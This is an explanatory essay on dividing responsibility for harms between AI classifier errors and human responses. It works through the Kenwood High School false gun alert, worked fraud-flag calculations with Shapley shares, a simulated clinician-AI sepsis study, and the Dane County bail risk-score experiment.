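# Attributing harm to model error and human response in deployed AI systems

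## How a model's error turns into a harm

Harm attribution for deployed AI systems means determining how much of a loss, such as an injury or a wrongful penalty, came from an error in a model's output and how much came from what people did with that output. The question arises wherever people act on a model's output, as when a detective follows up a face recognition match, a nurse answers an alarm, or a benefits office investigates claims flagged as suspicious. Many of these systems are classifiers, which sort cases into classes such as "likely fraud" and "not fraud", and their mistakes are at first only wrong entries in a file.

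A chain of events usually connects that entry to a harmed person. The model takes an input, such as a camera image, a claim form or a blood test, and produces an output, such as a flag or a risk score. In the human response, people check the output, accept it, override it or ignore it. An institution then acts, by sending police, stopping a payment or starting a treatment, and somebody is hurt, loses money or is handcuffed. An error can enter at any stage, and the people at the next stage can stop it, pass it on or make it worse. Some chains are shorter. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a survey of algorithms that look for welfare fraud, describes a Michigan system that accused tens of thousands of people with no human involvement.

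### A false gun alert in Baltimore County

A false alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025 shows the whole chain. Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was outside with friends after football practice, eating Doritos. The school district's security cameras use software called Omnilert to detect objects that resemble firearms, and at 7:04 p.m. it issued an alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the rest of the timeline. By 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed the alert and cancelled it, which should have ended the matter under the district's procedure. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who called the local precinct because it was after hours. At 7:23 the first officer arrived, responding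 to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. According to Allen's account in WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, officers got out of about eight cars, pointed guns at him and handcuffed him.

The reviewers caught the model's error within two minutes, but a person who had missed their decision passed it on. The error also got worse along the way. Three reviewers had judged the picture harmless, but the officers received a report of somebody with a weapon.

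Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated why. According to The Banner, a local news outlet, the principal had opened the alert from a text message and paused the video to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. The alert had gone to fifteen people, ten of them in the police department. Investigators could not verify that administrators had attended the training they were supposed to have had, because nobody produced attendance logs.

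*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) describes the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an organisation puts several barriers between a hazard and an accident, every barrier has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Holes close to the accident, such as the principal's call, are active failures. Holes further back, such as a phone display that can hide a cancellation, are latent conditions. Fixing a latent condition often does more good, because one latent condition can cause many different slips at the front line.

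Wong and Pawlicki also warn against relying on the number of barriers. Two checkers can fail for the same reason. In an overly busy clinic, for example, time pressure can make every physicist miss the same item in a treatment plan. And when a later barrier works, people seldom notice that an earlier one failed. In fraud detection, a caseworker's review likewise adds little protection if it relies on the same out-of-date income record that triggered the flag.

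### Error rates and base rates

A classifier can produce a false positive, flagging a case it shouldn't, as happened at Kenwood, or a false negative, missing a case it should flag. A lawsuit over a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 alleges a false negative. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the claim is that Omnilert was running but failed to identify the shooter's handgun before he fired. People have less chance to prevent harm from a false negative because they have no alert to review.

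How bad a classifier looks depends heavily on the choice of denominator. The false positive rate is the share of innocent or healthy cases that the classifier flags. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are actually fraudulent or diseased. The base rate links the two, and it is the share of all cases the system processes that involve fraud or disease.

In a hypothetical benefits office, a fraud classifier screens 100,000 honest claimants and 1,000 fraudulent ones. It flags 5% of the honest claimants and 80% of the fraudulent ones.

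| Claimants | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Total | 5,800 | 95,200 | 101,000 |

The classifier sorts about 95% of all claimants correctly, but only 800 of its 5,800 flags are right, a positive predictive value of about 14%. This happens without any malfunction. Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones a hundred to one, so the 5% of honest claimants it wrongly flags far outnumber the 80% of fraudulent ones it catches. The positive predictive value is bd / (bd + (1 − b)f), where b is the base rate of fraud, d is the share of fraudulent claims the classifier catches, and f is the false positive rate. If 10,000 of the same 101,000 claimants were fraudulent and the classifier kept the same two rates, it would raise 8,000 right flags and 4,550 wrong ones, and the positive predictive value would be about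 64%.

Downey argues in *Fairness and Fallacy* that if two groups commit crimes at different rates, a classifier whose predictions are equally reliable for both will make a different mix of errors in each. Evening out the errors would make the predictions more reliable for one group than for the other.

When a classifier looks for very rare events, false alarms can vastly outnumber real ones. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* cites a rough calculation by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, in which a search for terrorist plots in phone and location data yields tens of millions of false alarms for every real threat. The article also points out that most fire alarms are false but cause little inconvenience. A low positive predictive value means that most of the people a classifier flags are flagged wrongly, and how much this harms them depends on the response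 to the flag.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used an algorithm to pick out housing benefit claims at high risk of fraud or error. In the pilot, two of every three such cases had the wrong amount of benefit, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported that over three years of use, about two-thirds of the flagged claims turned out to be legitimate and more than 200,000 people wrongly faced investigation. The positive predictive value therefore fell from about 67% to about 33%. Either a worse classifier or a lower base rate of fraud and error among the wider set of claimants could explain the fall, and we can't tell which from the two percentages alone.

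A model's error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Students detained at Kenwood allege in a lawsuit that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. Matthews compares this with the inspector general's findings that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts sent on to the district required a call to the police. Some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so an alert that needs no police is not always a software mistake. In welfare, Gilman notes that fraud generally means an intentional misrepresentation or omission, so a fraud flag on someone who misread a form can be right about the overpayment but wrong about the fraud.

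### Why subtraction fails

In the hypothetical office, caseworkers review every flag and wrongly confirm 20% of the false ones, so 1,000 honest people receive a penalty (100,000 × 5% × 20%). How many of those penalties are attributable to the model?

Removing one party's errors and counting the penalties that remain does not show how to divide the fault between the model and the caseworkers. A perfect classifier would have flagged no honest claimants, so the caseworkers would have had no false flags to confirm and none of the 1,000 penalties would have occurred. Perfect caseworkers would have rejected all 5,000 false flags, which would also have prevented every penalty. The method therefore attributes 1,000 penalties to the model and another 1,000 to the caseworkers, twice as many as there were.

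Each error is what lawyers call a but-for cause of every penalty, meaning that the penalty would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the but-for test as by far the dominant explicit test for factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. A single harm can have any number of causes that pass this test. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives the example of Ted, who smoked for twenty years, lived beside a busy road and developed lung cancer. Smoking and air pollution may both have caused the cancer, so one should speak of "a cause" rather than "the cause", and the probabilities of the several causes can add up to more than 1.

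The effects of partial improvements don't add up either. Halving the classifier's false positive rate would prevent 500 of the 1,000 penalties, and so would halving the caseworkers' rate of wrong confirmation. Doing both would prevent 750, not 1,000, and leave 250. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one cause depends on the level of the other.

Perfection is only one possible reference standard, the performance with which we compare what actually happened. Dawid and colleagues insist that a counterfactual question is not precise until someone specifies the alternative. The model's excess errors account for 400 penalties when we compare it with a classifier that has a false positive rate of 3%, and the caseworkers' excess errors account for 250 when we compare them with caseworkers who wrongly confirm 15% of false flags. These figures hold only if each party would behave the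 same way after the other improved, which may not be true. Caseworkers might trust a better classifier too much (automation bias), or stop reading flags carefully after seeing thousands of useless ones (alert fatigue).

The answer also depends on which harm is counted. The 4,000 honest claimants whom the caseworkers cleared had still been investigated, and the investigation was the harm at issue in the British case. A perfect classifier would have prevented all 5,000 investigations, while perfect caseworkers would have prevented none of them.

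### Cause, blame and payment

A caseworker who confirms a false flag has helped to cause a penalty, but whether she is to blame and whether she or her employer is liable are separate questions. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them, building on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. A person is causally responsible for a harm if she is one of its causes, even if she is not the only or most important one. Moral responsibility also requires that she could in practice have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. She deserves blame only if she also fell short of a duty or a standard of care. Liability for negligence requires a legal duty, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that is of a kind the duty covers.

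On this account, causing a harm is necessary but not sufficient for blame or liability. Suppose the caseworker had four minutes for each file and could not open the records behind the flag. She would have caused the penalty just as much as a colleague who had plenty of time but was too lazy to check, but she would deserve far less blame. The model can also be a cause, but Porter and colleagues hold that it can be neither blameworthy nor liable because it is not a moral agent or a legal person.

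People who don't separate the model's error from the human response tend to blame the person closest to the harm. Porter and colleagues point to the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports experiments in which people judging an error by a human-AI team shifted responsibility onto the human, even when they were that human. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) found that participants judged a human more causal than an AI system that performed the same action, but assigned the AI more causal responsibility when it chose the means itself. These findings are evidence of how people judge responsibility,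 but they are a poor guide to how much each party contributed to the harm.

A party can owe money for a harm that it neither caused nor was to blame for. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that an insurer pays for a flood if the policy covers floods. When several wrongdoers' acts were each necessary for a harm, Anglo-American law commonly holds each of them liable for all of it. A later person's carelessness usually does not release the earlier wrongdoer from liability. The later act generally has to be intentional, or sometimes reckless, to do so.

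Liability for what happened at Kenwood is still undecided. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) reports that the students filed a complaint on 17 November 2026 against Omnilert, the school district, Baltimore County and others, alleging negligence, false imprisonment and violations of constitutional rights. Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed, by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for human review. Even if that is entirely true, the alert would still be a but-for cause of what happened.

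### One person's harm and a rate across many

Evidence that explains why officers handcuffed Taki Allen may not explain why a district gets so many false alarms, or the reverse. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) explains that American courts distinguish specific causation (whether an agent harmed a particular person) from general causation (whether it can cause such harm), and that epidemiology focuses on the general question.

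Dawid and colleagues use an invented aspirin trial to illustrate the gap between deciding whether to take a drug and knowing whether it caused a recovery. In the trial, 12% of patients recover from a headache without aspirin and 30% recover with it. These rates are all Ann needs to decide whether to take an aspirin. If she takes it and recovers, however, they only put limits on the probability that the aspirin was the cause, because nobody can observe the same headache both with and without the pill. If everyone who would have recovered anyway also recovers with aspirin, the drug caused 18 of every 30 recoveries among those who took it, or 60%. If aspirin also prevents some recoveries that would have happened without it, the share is higher and could reach 100%.

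The same reasoning applies to benefits. Suppose, for this comparison only, that a randomised trial established that the office's old procedure penalised 0.4% of honest claimants and that the new one, with the classifier, penalises 1%. The new procedure then adds 600 wrongful penalties per 100,000 honest claimants. The ratio of the two rates is 2.5, as in Ann's case, so the probability that the old procedure would have spared a given honest claimant who was penalised under the new one is between 60% and 100%. The lower limit is 1 minus the reciprocal of the ratio. A ratio above 2 therefore makes causation more likely than not, provided that the claimant resembles the people in the trial. However, Dawid and colleagues point out that a ratio below 2 does not show that the exposure probably made no difference.

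Her own file might narrow the range, for instance if it showed that a caseworker had opened an inquiry before the flag arrived. Kenwood has that sort of record, with the time of each decision. It explains one evening far better than any percentage could, but it doesn't show how often principals miss a cancellation.

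## Methods for dividing a harm between a model and a person

Under the but-for test, something is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works well for identifying causes but badly for dividing a harm among them, because the resulting shares can add up to much more or much less than the whole harm.

The shares of a harm that a but-for test assigns to the model and the person can add up to zero. Suppose a benefits office investigates a claim whenever its classifier flags it or a neighbour sends in a tip, and one honest claimant attracts both. Either would have been enough on its own, so neither is a but-for cause of the investigation. Braham and van Hees, in *Degrees of Causation*, use a different test, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the harm. The flag passes this test because it was enough to start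 an investigation when combined with the office's rule, and the rule alone was not.

### Why but-for shares exceed 100%

The shares of responsibility assigned to the causes of a harm usually add up to more than 100%. *The causal pie model* borrows an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, in which the lights at home need bulbs, wires, switches that are on, a power grid and a power source. If any one of these is missing, there is no light, so each is 100% responsible for the light and the total is 500%.

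Epidemiologists face the same problem in whole populations. Their attributable fraction is the share of disease cases that would not occur without an exposure such as smoking. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, quote a worldwide study of deaths from oesophageal cancer that attributed 39.1% to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to a diet low in fruit, 18.6% to high body mass index and 7.3% to chewing tobacco. These add up to 115.8%. If a man's cancer developed only because he both smoked and drank, his death counts under both smoking and alcohol.

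Double counting does little harm when the aim is prevention. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* treats it as an opportunity, since health authorities can choose which of several causes to tackle. Double counting becomes a problem when people read the fractions as shares that must add up to 100%. According to *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, some reports on breast cancer took a fraction of about 25% for the major risk factors to imply that the other 75% of the disease was not understood. By that reasoning, the bulb's 100% would mean that the switch plays no part.

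Shares can overlap in the same way even when they total less than 100%. Lee and Wu estimate that, among men in Taiwan, removing smoking would prevent 46.8% of deaths from oral cancer, and removing betel quid (a stimulant that people chew) would prevent 45.6%. These figures add up to 92.4%, but removing both habits would prevent only 65.3% of the deaths, because the 27.1% that required both habits are counted twice in the sum. Lee and Wu attribute 19.7% of the deaths to smoking alone, 18.5% to betel quid alone, 27.1% to the combination and 34.7% to neither. Their method depends on assumptions that they say are difficult to check, including that neither habit ever protects anyone from the disease. It also doesn't determine how to divide the 27.1% between the two habits.

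Assigning each death to a single cause also makes the total come to 100%. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* (2026) objects to this practice in global health statistics. Removing a cause would prevent exactly the losses assigned to it only if the causes were independent, and they rarely are. A register that assigned each AI accident to either "software" or "human error" would have the same defect.

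### Bricks, mortar and degrees of causation

The geneticist Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 essay, argued that when causes interact to produce a single event, nobody can say how much of the event each one produced. If two men lay bricks for a wall, counting each man's bricks shows how much he contributed. But if one man lays the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, it would be absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of brick and mortar. Lewontin thought it just as absurd to ask how many inches of a man's height come from his genes.

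*Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010), an essay that dates from 1988, starts with a case in which physicists can say which of two causes contributed more. A particle accelerates under both gravity and an electrical force. Newton's law gives the gravitational force, Coulomb's law gives the electrical one, and the two forces add.

In the hypothetical benefits office, we can't divide the wrongful penalties between the classifier and the caseworkers by counting, because each penalty requires an error by both. The classifier must wrongly flag a claimant, and a caseworker must then confirm the flag. If the classifier instead cut off some claimants automatically while the caseworkers picked out others on their own, we could count the claimants each had harmed.

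Scientists often avoid this difficulty by measuring how much of the variation between cases is associated with variation in each cause. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which cases are in the population. Suppose twenty benefits offices use the same classifier on similar claimants and differ only in how carefully their caseworkers check its flags. All the variation in wrongful penalties between offices then comes from the caseworkers, even though none of those penalties would have occurred without a false flag. An auditor who compared the offices might wrongly conclude that the classifier didn't contribute to the harm.

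Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, go further and deny that the causing of a particular event comes in degrees. Sartorio's *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* also denies that one cause of an event can be more of a cause than another. Baron and colleagues list at least seven rival measures, which can rank the same causes differently. In a forest fire, oxygen was more necessary than the lightning, because a careless smoker might have started the fire without the lightning. But the lightning came closer to being sufficient, because forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn. Baron and colleagues recommend instead measuring quantities such as how much pollution each person caused. If one person's toxic waste stays in a lake and another's evaporates almost completely, the first person has caused more pollution, and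 we can hold him more culpable for that without calling him "more of a cause".

Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that degrees of causation can be useful even if there is no unique way to measure them. One map of the influences on obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links, and anyone who wants to intervene has to decide which of them matter most. They also cite psychological experiments in which people's ratings of causes follow stable patterns. For example, when winning a prize requires both rolling a six and tossing heads, people rate the six as more of a cause because it was less likely.

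Such patterns don't settle how to divide a harm. In the benefits office, 5% of honest claimants get a false flag and caseworkers confirm 20% of those flags, so people might give the flag more causal weight because it is the less likely event. But Carro and Lagnado found that in some of their scenarios people gave more causal weight to whoever carried out the harmful act, whether human or AI, which would point to the caseworker.

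The philosophers disagree less than they appear to about how to divide a harm in practice. Illari and colleagues agree with their opponents that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility. Both sides can also accept a statement such as "more careful checking would have prevented 750 penalties", which gives a quantity and what it measures.

### Dividing the wrongful penalties

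That figure comes from comparing the office with standards that are good but not perfect. Suppose the classifier ought to flag only 2.5% of honest claimants instead of 5%, and caseworkers ought to wrongly confirm only 5% of false flags instead of 20%. For 100,000 honest claimants, each combination gives the following number of wrongful penalties.

| | Caseworkers confirm 5% of false flags | Caseworkers confirm 20% of false flags |
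|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags 2.5% of honest claimants | 125 | 500 |
| Classifier flags 5% of honest claimants | 250 | 1,000 |

Even when both parties meet their standards, 125 honest people receive a penalty, so the harm to divide is the 875 penalties above that number. Bringing the classifier alone up to standard would prevent 500 penalties, and bringing the caseworkers alone up to standard would prevent 750. The two figures add up to 1,250, or 143% of the harm to divide.

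The classifier's fault alone adds 125 penalties to the baseline, and the caseworkers' fault alone adds 375. The remaining 375 penalties are the overlap, which occurs only when both faults are present.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, divides the overlap by adding the faults one at a time and averaging what each adds over both possible orders. If the classifier's fault comes first, it adds 125 penalties and the caseworkers' fault then adds 750. If the caseworkers' fault comes first, it adds 375 and the classifier's then adds 500. The classifier's share is therefore 312.5 penalties and the caseworkers' share is 562.5, or 36% and 64% of the excess.

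| Method | Classifier | Caseworkers | Both together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for savings | 500 | 750 | – | 1,250 |
| Separate share for the interaction | 125 | 375 | 375 | 875 |
| Shapley shares | 312.5 | 562.5 | – | 875 |

One argument for the Shapley value is a 1985 theorem that it is the only rule with four properties. The shares add up to the total, a party that adds nothing gets nothing, and parties that contribute equally get equal shares. The fourth property is that a party's share depends only on what it adds to each possible combination of the others, and never falls when those additions grow. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) apply this theorem in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*.

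With two parties, these rules split the 375 interaction penalties equally. Nothing in the office's files could show that an equal split is correct, so Lewontin's argument still stands. The Shapley share is a convention for dividing what two causes did together, and its advantage over the but-for savings is that it avoids counting the same penalty twice. An office deciding what to fix first should still look at the savings, because better checking would prevent 750 penalties, not just its Shapley share of 562.5.

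### How the reference standard changes the answer

If 5% was too strict a standard for the caseworkers and 10% is right, the baseline rises to 250 penalties. Either fault alone brings the number to 500, and both together still bring it to 1,000. Each party's Shapley share is now 375, so the split moves from 36/64 to 50/50 even though nobody in the office has done anything differently. With a standard of 15%, the classifier's share would be 70%.

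In general, let *N* be the number of honest claimants, *f* the classifier's false positive rate and *c* the caseworkers' rate of wrong confirmation, with *f*₀ and *c*₀ as the standards. The Shapley shares are then:

- classifier: *N*(*f* − *f*₀)(*c* + *c*₀) / 2
- caseworkers: *N*(*c* − *c*₀)(*f* + *f*₀) / 2

The party whose actual error rate is the larger multiple of its standard gets the larger share. Perfection is an especially unhelpful standard because if *f*₀ and *c*₀ are both zero, the two shares are always equal, even if one party is far more careless than the other.

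Epidemiologists also have to choose a standard. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* defines the attributable fraction relative to an alternative level of exposure, which for tobacco is often no smoking at all. Any one person could in principle meet that standard, but a classifier can usually avoid every false positive only by flagging almost nobody, and so missing almost all the fraud. A more realistic standard might be the best classifier the office could have bought for the same money, or the error rate the vendor promised.

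The standard for the caseworkers might be what a trained colleague achieves in the time available. If that time is four minutes a file, even a good colleague may miss a lot, and the caseworkers' share of the harm will be small. The calculation leaves out the manager who set the four-minute limit, and including the manager would change all the shares again.

The share therefore depends on a normative choice about what each party ought to have achieved. We can measure how often the caseworkers err and how often others in their position err, but we can't calculate a percentage without also deciding how much error to accept.

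### When the model changes what people do

So far the caseworkers' 20% confirmation rate for false flags has been a fixed habit. Suppose instead that the office replaces an old classifier that flags 2.5% of honest claimants with a new one that flags 5%. The caseworkers used to confirm 5% of false flags, but they now confirm 20% because they have to hurry through a much larger pile. The four numbers in the table stay the same, but the new classifier is a but-for cause of the whole excess. Without it, neither error rate would have gone up, and there would have been 875 fewer penalties.

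We can split these 875 additional penalties into a direct effect and an indirect effect, which is the part caused by the change in what people do. If the caseworkers had kept checking as carefully as before, the new classifier would have raised the number of penalties from 125 to 250, a direct effect of 125. Because they hurried, the number rose further to 1,000, an indirect effect of 750.

We could also count in the opposite order. Hurried caseworkers with the old classifier would have produced 500 penalties, so the indirect effect is 375 and the direct effect is the remaining 500. Each effect differs between the two orders by the 375 interaction penalties. Adding the smaller figure for each effect therefore accounts for only 500 of the 875, while adding the larger figures gives 1,250.

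A randomised trial, such as the bail experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, can measure the total effect of introducing a model. The direct effect is harder to measure because it depends on what would have happened if the office had received the new classifier's flags but kept its old standard of checking.

The model's and the staff's faults can be related, and any division of an indirect effect between them should account for that. In this version of the story, the new classifier caused the caseworkers' lapse. The caseworkers are still a cause of the penalties, and they may deserve some blame if they could have reported the backlog and didn't. But a division that treats their 20% as a fact about the caseworkers alone will underestimate the new classifier's effect.

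### A simulated clinician and an AI

In many workplaces the model and the person take turns acting repeatedly, each reacting to what the other has done. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, study this with a simulated intensive-care patient who has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round an AI recommends one of eight treatments, each a different combination of antibiotics, mechanical ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A simulated clinician then accepts the recommendation or overrides it. The treatment succeeds if the patient survives for 20 rounds or goes home earlier. To give the clinician a reason to override, the researchers trained the AI on slightly wrong probabilities, so that it recommends vasopressors less often than the clinician would.

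Suppose that the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died, and that recommending treatment E would probably have saved the patient. E may simply be the better treatment. But it is also possible that the clinician would have responded to E by overriding it, then or later, with something that worked. To separate the two explanations, Triantafyllou and colleagues define an agent-specific effect, which is the part of an action's effect that runs through a chosen agent's behaviour. For the clinician they calculate it in three steps:

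1. Imagine that the AI recommends E, let everyone react naturally, and write down what the clinician does from then on.
2. Return to the real sequence of events and keep all the AI's actual recommendations, including C.
3. Replace the clinician's actual decisions with those from step 1, and see how much the patient's chance of survival changes.

An older approach, the path-specific effect, switches individual links in the chain of causes on and off, but it can miss effects that pass through the clinician's actions. For example, a clinician might ignore the AI's advice but take over whenever the patient becomes critical. A different early recommendation could change the patient's condition, and so change when the clinician steps in. One natural version of the path-specific effect is always zero here because it blocks the link through the patient's condition. Another version avoids that problem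 but can show an effect through a clinician who never overrides anything.

The researchers simulated 100 failed treatments at each of several levels of trust, a number that sets how readily the clinician accepts the AI's recommendations. They found 9,197 single changes of action that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. At a fairly high trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions in this group had a clinician-specific effect above 75 points. Judging the AI's original recommendation by the total effect alone would be misleading in these cases, because a large improvement was available through the clinician's behaviour. The 40% figure covers only the most consequential changes, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens with ordinary recommendations.

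In their decomposition paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues also divide the whole effect of one decision. In their example, the clinician followed the AI's advice at step 10 and gave antibiotics with ventilation, and the treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI and given antibiotics with vasopressors, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of succeeding. Of this effect, 45.6% comes through the later actions of the clinician and the AI, and 54.4% comes through the patient's condition. The two parts add up to the whole effect because the researchers measure them from opposite starting points, as we did when we counted 125 and 750 for the new classifier. They then use the Shapley value to divide the 45.6% between the clinician and the AI, and the AI gets the larger share.

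One study examined 8,728 alternative actions with similarly large effects in 600 failed treatments. The sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95%. The Shapley shares always added up to the joint effect because they are defined to do so.

These percentages are shares of the effect of the clinician's decision at step 10, not shares of fault for the failed treatment. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's later behaviour might bear 73.5% of the blame for that decision. The other 26.5% is the part of that effect that would have run through different AI recommendations later on. The AI's bad advice at step 10 gets no share, because the calculation begins with the clinician's decision to follow it.

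In the results for trust, the part of the effect that runs through the clinician shrinks as trust rises and reaches zero when the clinician accepts every recommendation. Triantafyllou and colleagues find this intuitive, since such a clinician has no influence on the treatment. But accepting every recommendation is an extreme form of automation bias. The clinician's part is zero because the method compares the clinician with the same uncritical clinician in slightly different circumstances. If it used a clinician who checks recommendations as the standard, the failure to override would count as a contribution, possibly a large one.

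Records alone can't always show what would have happened otherwise, because several causal models can fit the same records and imply different answers, as with Ann's aspirin. The researchers get a single answer by assuming "noise monotonicity". Roughly, this means that the possible results have a fixed ranking, and a higher random draw never leads to a lower-ranked result, whatever the circumstances. In a simpler simulation where they knew the right ranking, assuming a wrong one could cause large errors. The sepsis results changed fairly little under five other rankings chosen at random. A real hospital would also first have to estimate the probabilities that the simulator supplies.

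### Errors that a human would have made anyway

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, assign each error to somebody instead of calculating shares. They consider a system in which an AI decides alone when it is confident and otherwise passes the case to a human, which they call "flagging". They compare this system with a human who decides every case without the AI. The blameworthiness of using the system is how much it increases the probability of error relative to that human, or zero if there is no increase, and they reduce it if the system saves time or money.

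An individual error is "inevitable" if the human alone would also have made it, and "avoidable" otherwise. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin tried the scheme on 5,863 chest X-rays, using a weak image classifier as the AI and a stronger one in place of a doctor.

| Type of error | Who is responsible | Errors in the X-ray test |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | The AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism | 73 |
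| Inevitable, not flagged | The AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism | 83 |
| Inevitable, flagged | The human | 2 |

They prefer this to Shapley shares, arguing that the Shapley value gives more blame to whoever contributes more to a task. That objection is fair when dividing up the work, but not when dividing the excess harm over a standard. In the benefits office, the classifier processes all 100,000 honest claimants and the caseworkers see only 5,000 of them, yet the caseworkers' share in the first calculation is 64%. If the classifier met its standard, its share would be zero however many claims it handled.

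The objection is partly right. If two caseworkers make mistakes at the same rate and one handles twice as many files, her share of the harm will be twice her colleague's. This correctly measures her contribution, but she is no more careless. The remedy is to keep blame out of the Shapley calculation.

The scheme's treatment of the 83 unflagged inevitable errors is more doubtful. Flagging them would have changed nothing, because the human would have made the same mistakes. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin admit that holding the AI responsible for these errors may seem counterintuitive, but they answer that an AI should always consider whether asking a human might help. That is a sensible rule for how the system should behave, since nobody can know in advance which cases the human would get right. But breaking it did not make these 83 diagnoses any worse.

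A better defence is that the AI made the 83 decisions and the human never saw the images. A backup that would also have failed doesn't stop the actual decision from being a cause, just as the neighbour's tip didn't stop the classifier's flag from being one. Even if we accept this, better flagging would have prevented at most 73 of the 158 errors. A hospital that took the scheme's total of 156 as the number of errors better flagging could prevent would greatly overestimate the benefit.

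The scheme also handles automation bias poorly. Suppose the AI flags an X-ray for review and shows the doctor its tentative diagnosis, which is wrong. She accepts it, although she would have got the case right on her own. The scheme defines this error as avoidable and so assigns responsibility to the AI and the designer, even though the AI asked for help and the doctor made the final mistake. The X-ray test provides no evidence about such cases, because it involved no doctor whom the AI could have misled.

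Such rules can also change how people behave. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers how agents should choose strategies when they know how responsibility will be allocated. Under the rule of Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, a designer could escape all responsibility in the X-ray test by making the AI flag every image. This would eliminate the 73 avoidable errors but leave the doctor responsible for all of the other 85.

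## The bail experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County tested a risk score for people awaiting trial. The judge saw the score in about half of the bail hearings, selected at random, and decided the others without it. Comparing the two groups therefore shows what difference the score made. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Imai, Jiang and colleagues, this was the first field experiment of its kind.

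At these hearings the judge chooses between a signature bond, which releases the arrestee without payment, and cash bail, which requires a deposit before release. Some people given cash bail pay it and leave jail, and some given signature bonds stay in jail because immigration or other authorities have asked the jail to hold them. The trial therefore measures harm as needless cash bail rather than needless imprisonment.

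The score is called the Public Safety Assessment. Scientists funded by Arnold Ventures built it from past data on arrestees, according to Harvard's Access to Justice Lab, which led the trial. Its points table uses age and nine facts about criminal history, but not race or gender. In Imai (2025), slides also titled *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a pending charge adds 1 point to the score for the risk of missing a court date, a previous conviction adds 1, and one missed date in the past two years adds 2. An arrestee with all three has 4 points, which is level 4 of 6. The assessment also includes a similar six-level score for new crimes and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crimes. A fixed formula then turns the three results into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail.

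Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests from the trial and present their results as an illustration of their method. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarise the trial's final report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*.

### How the judge used the recommendation

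The computer calculated a recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge did not see it, so we can compare the judge's decisions with the recommendations in both groups.

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
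| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Total | | 943 | 948 |

The judge departed from the recommendation in 284 cases (30.1%) without the score and 232 cases (24.5%) with it. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In about 70% of the disagreements in each group, the recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision.

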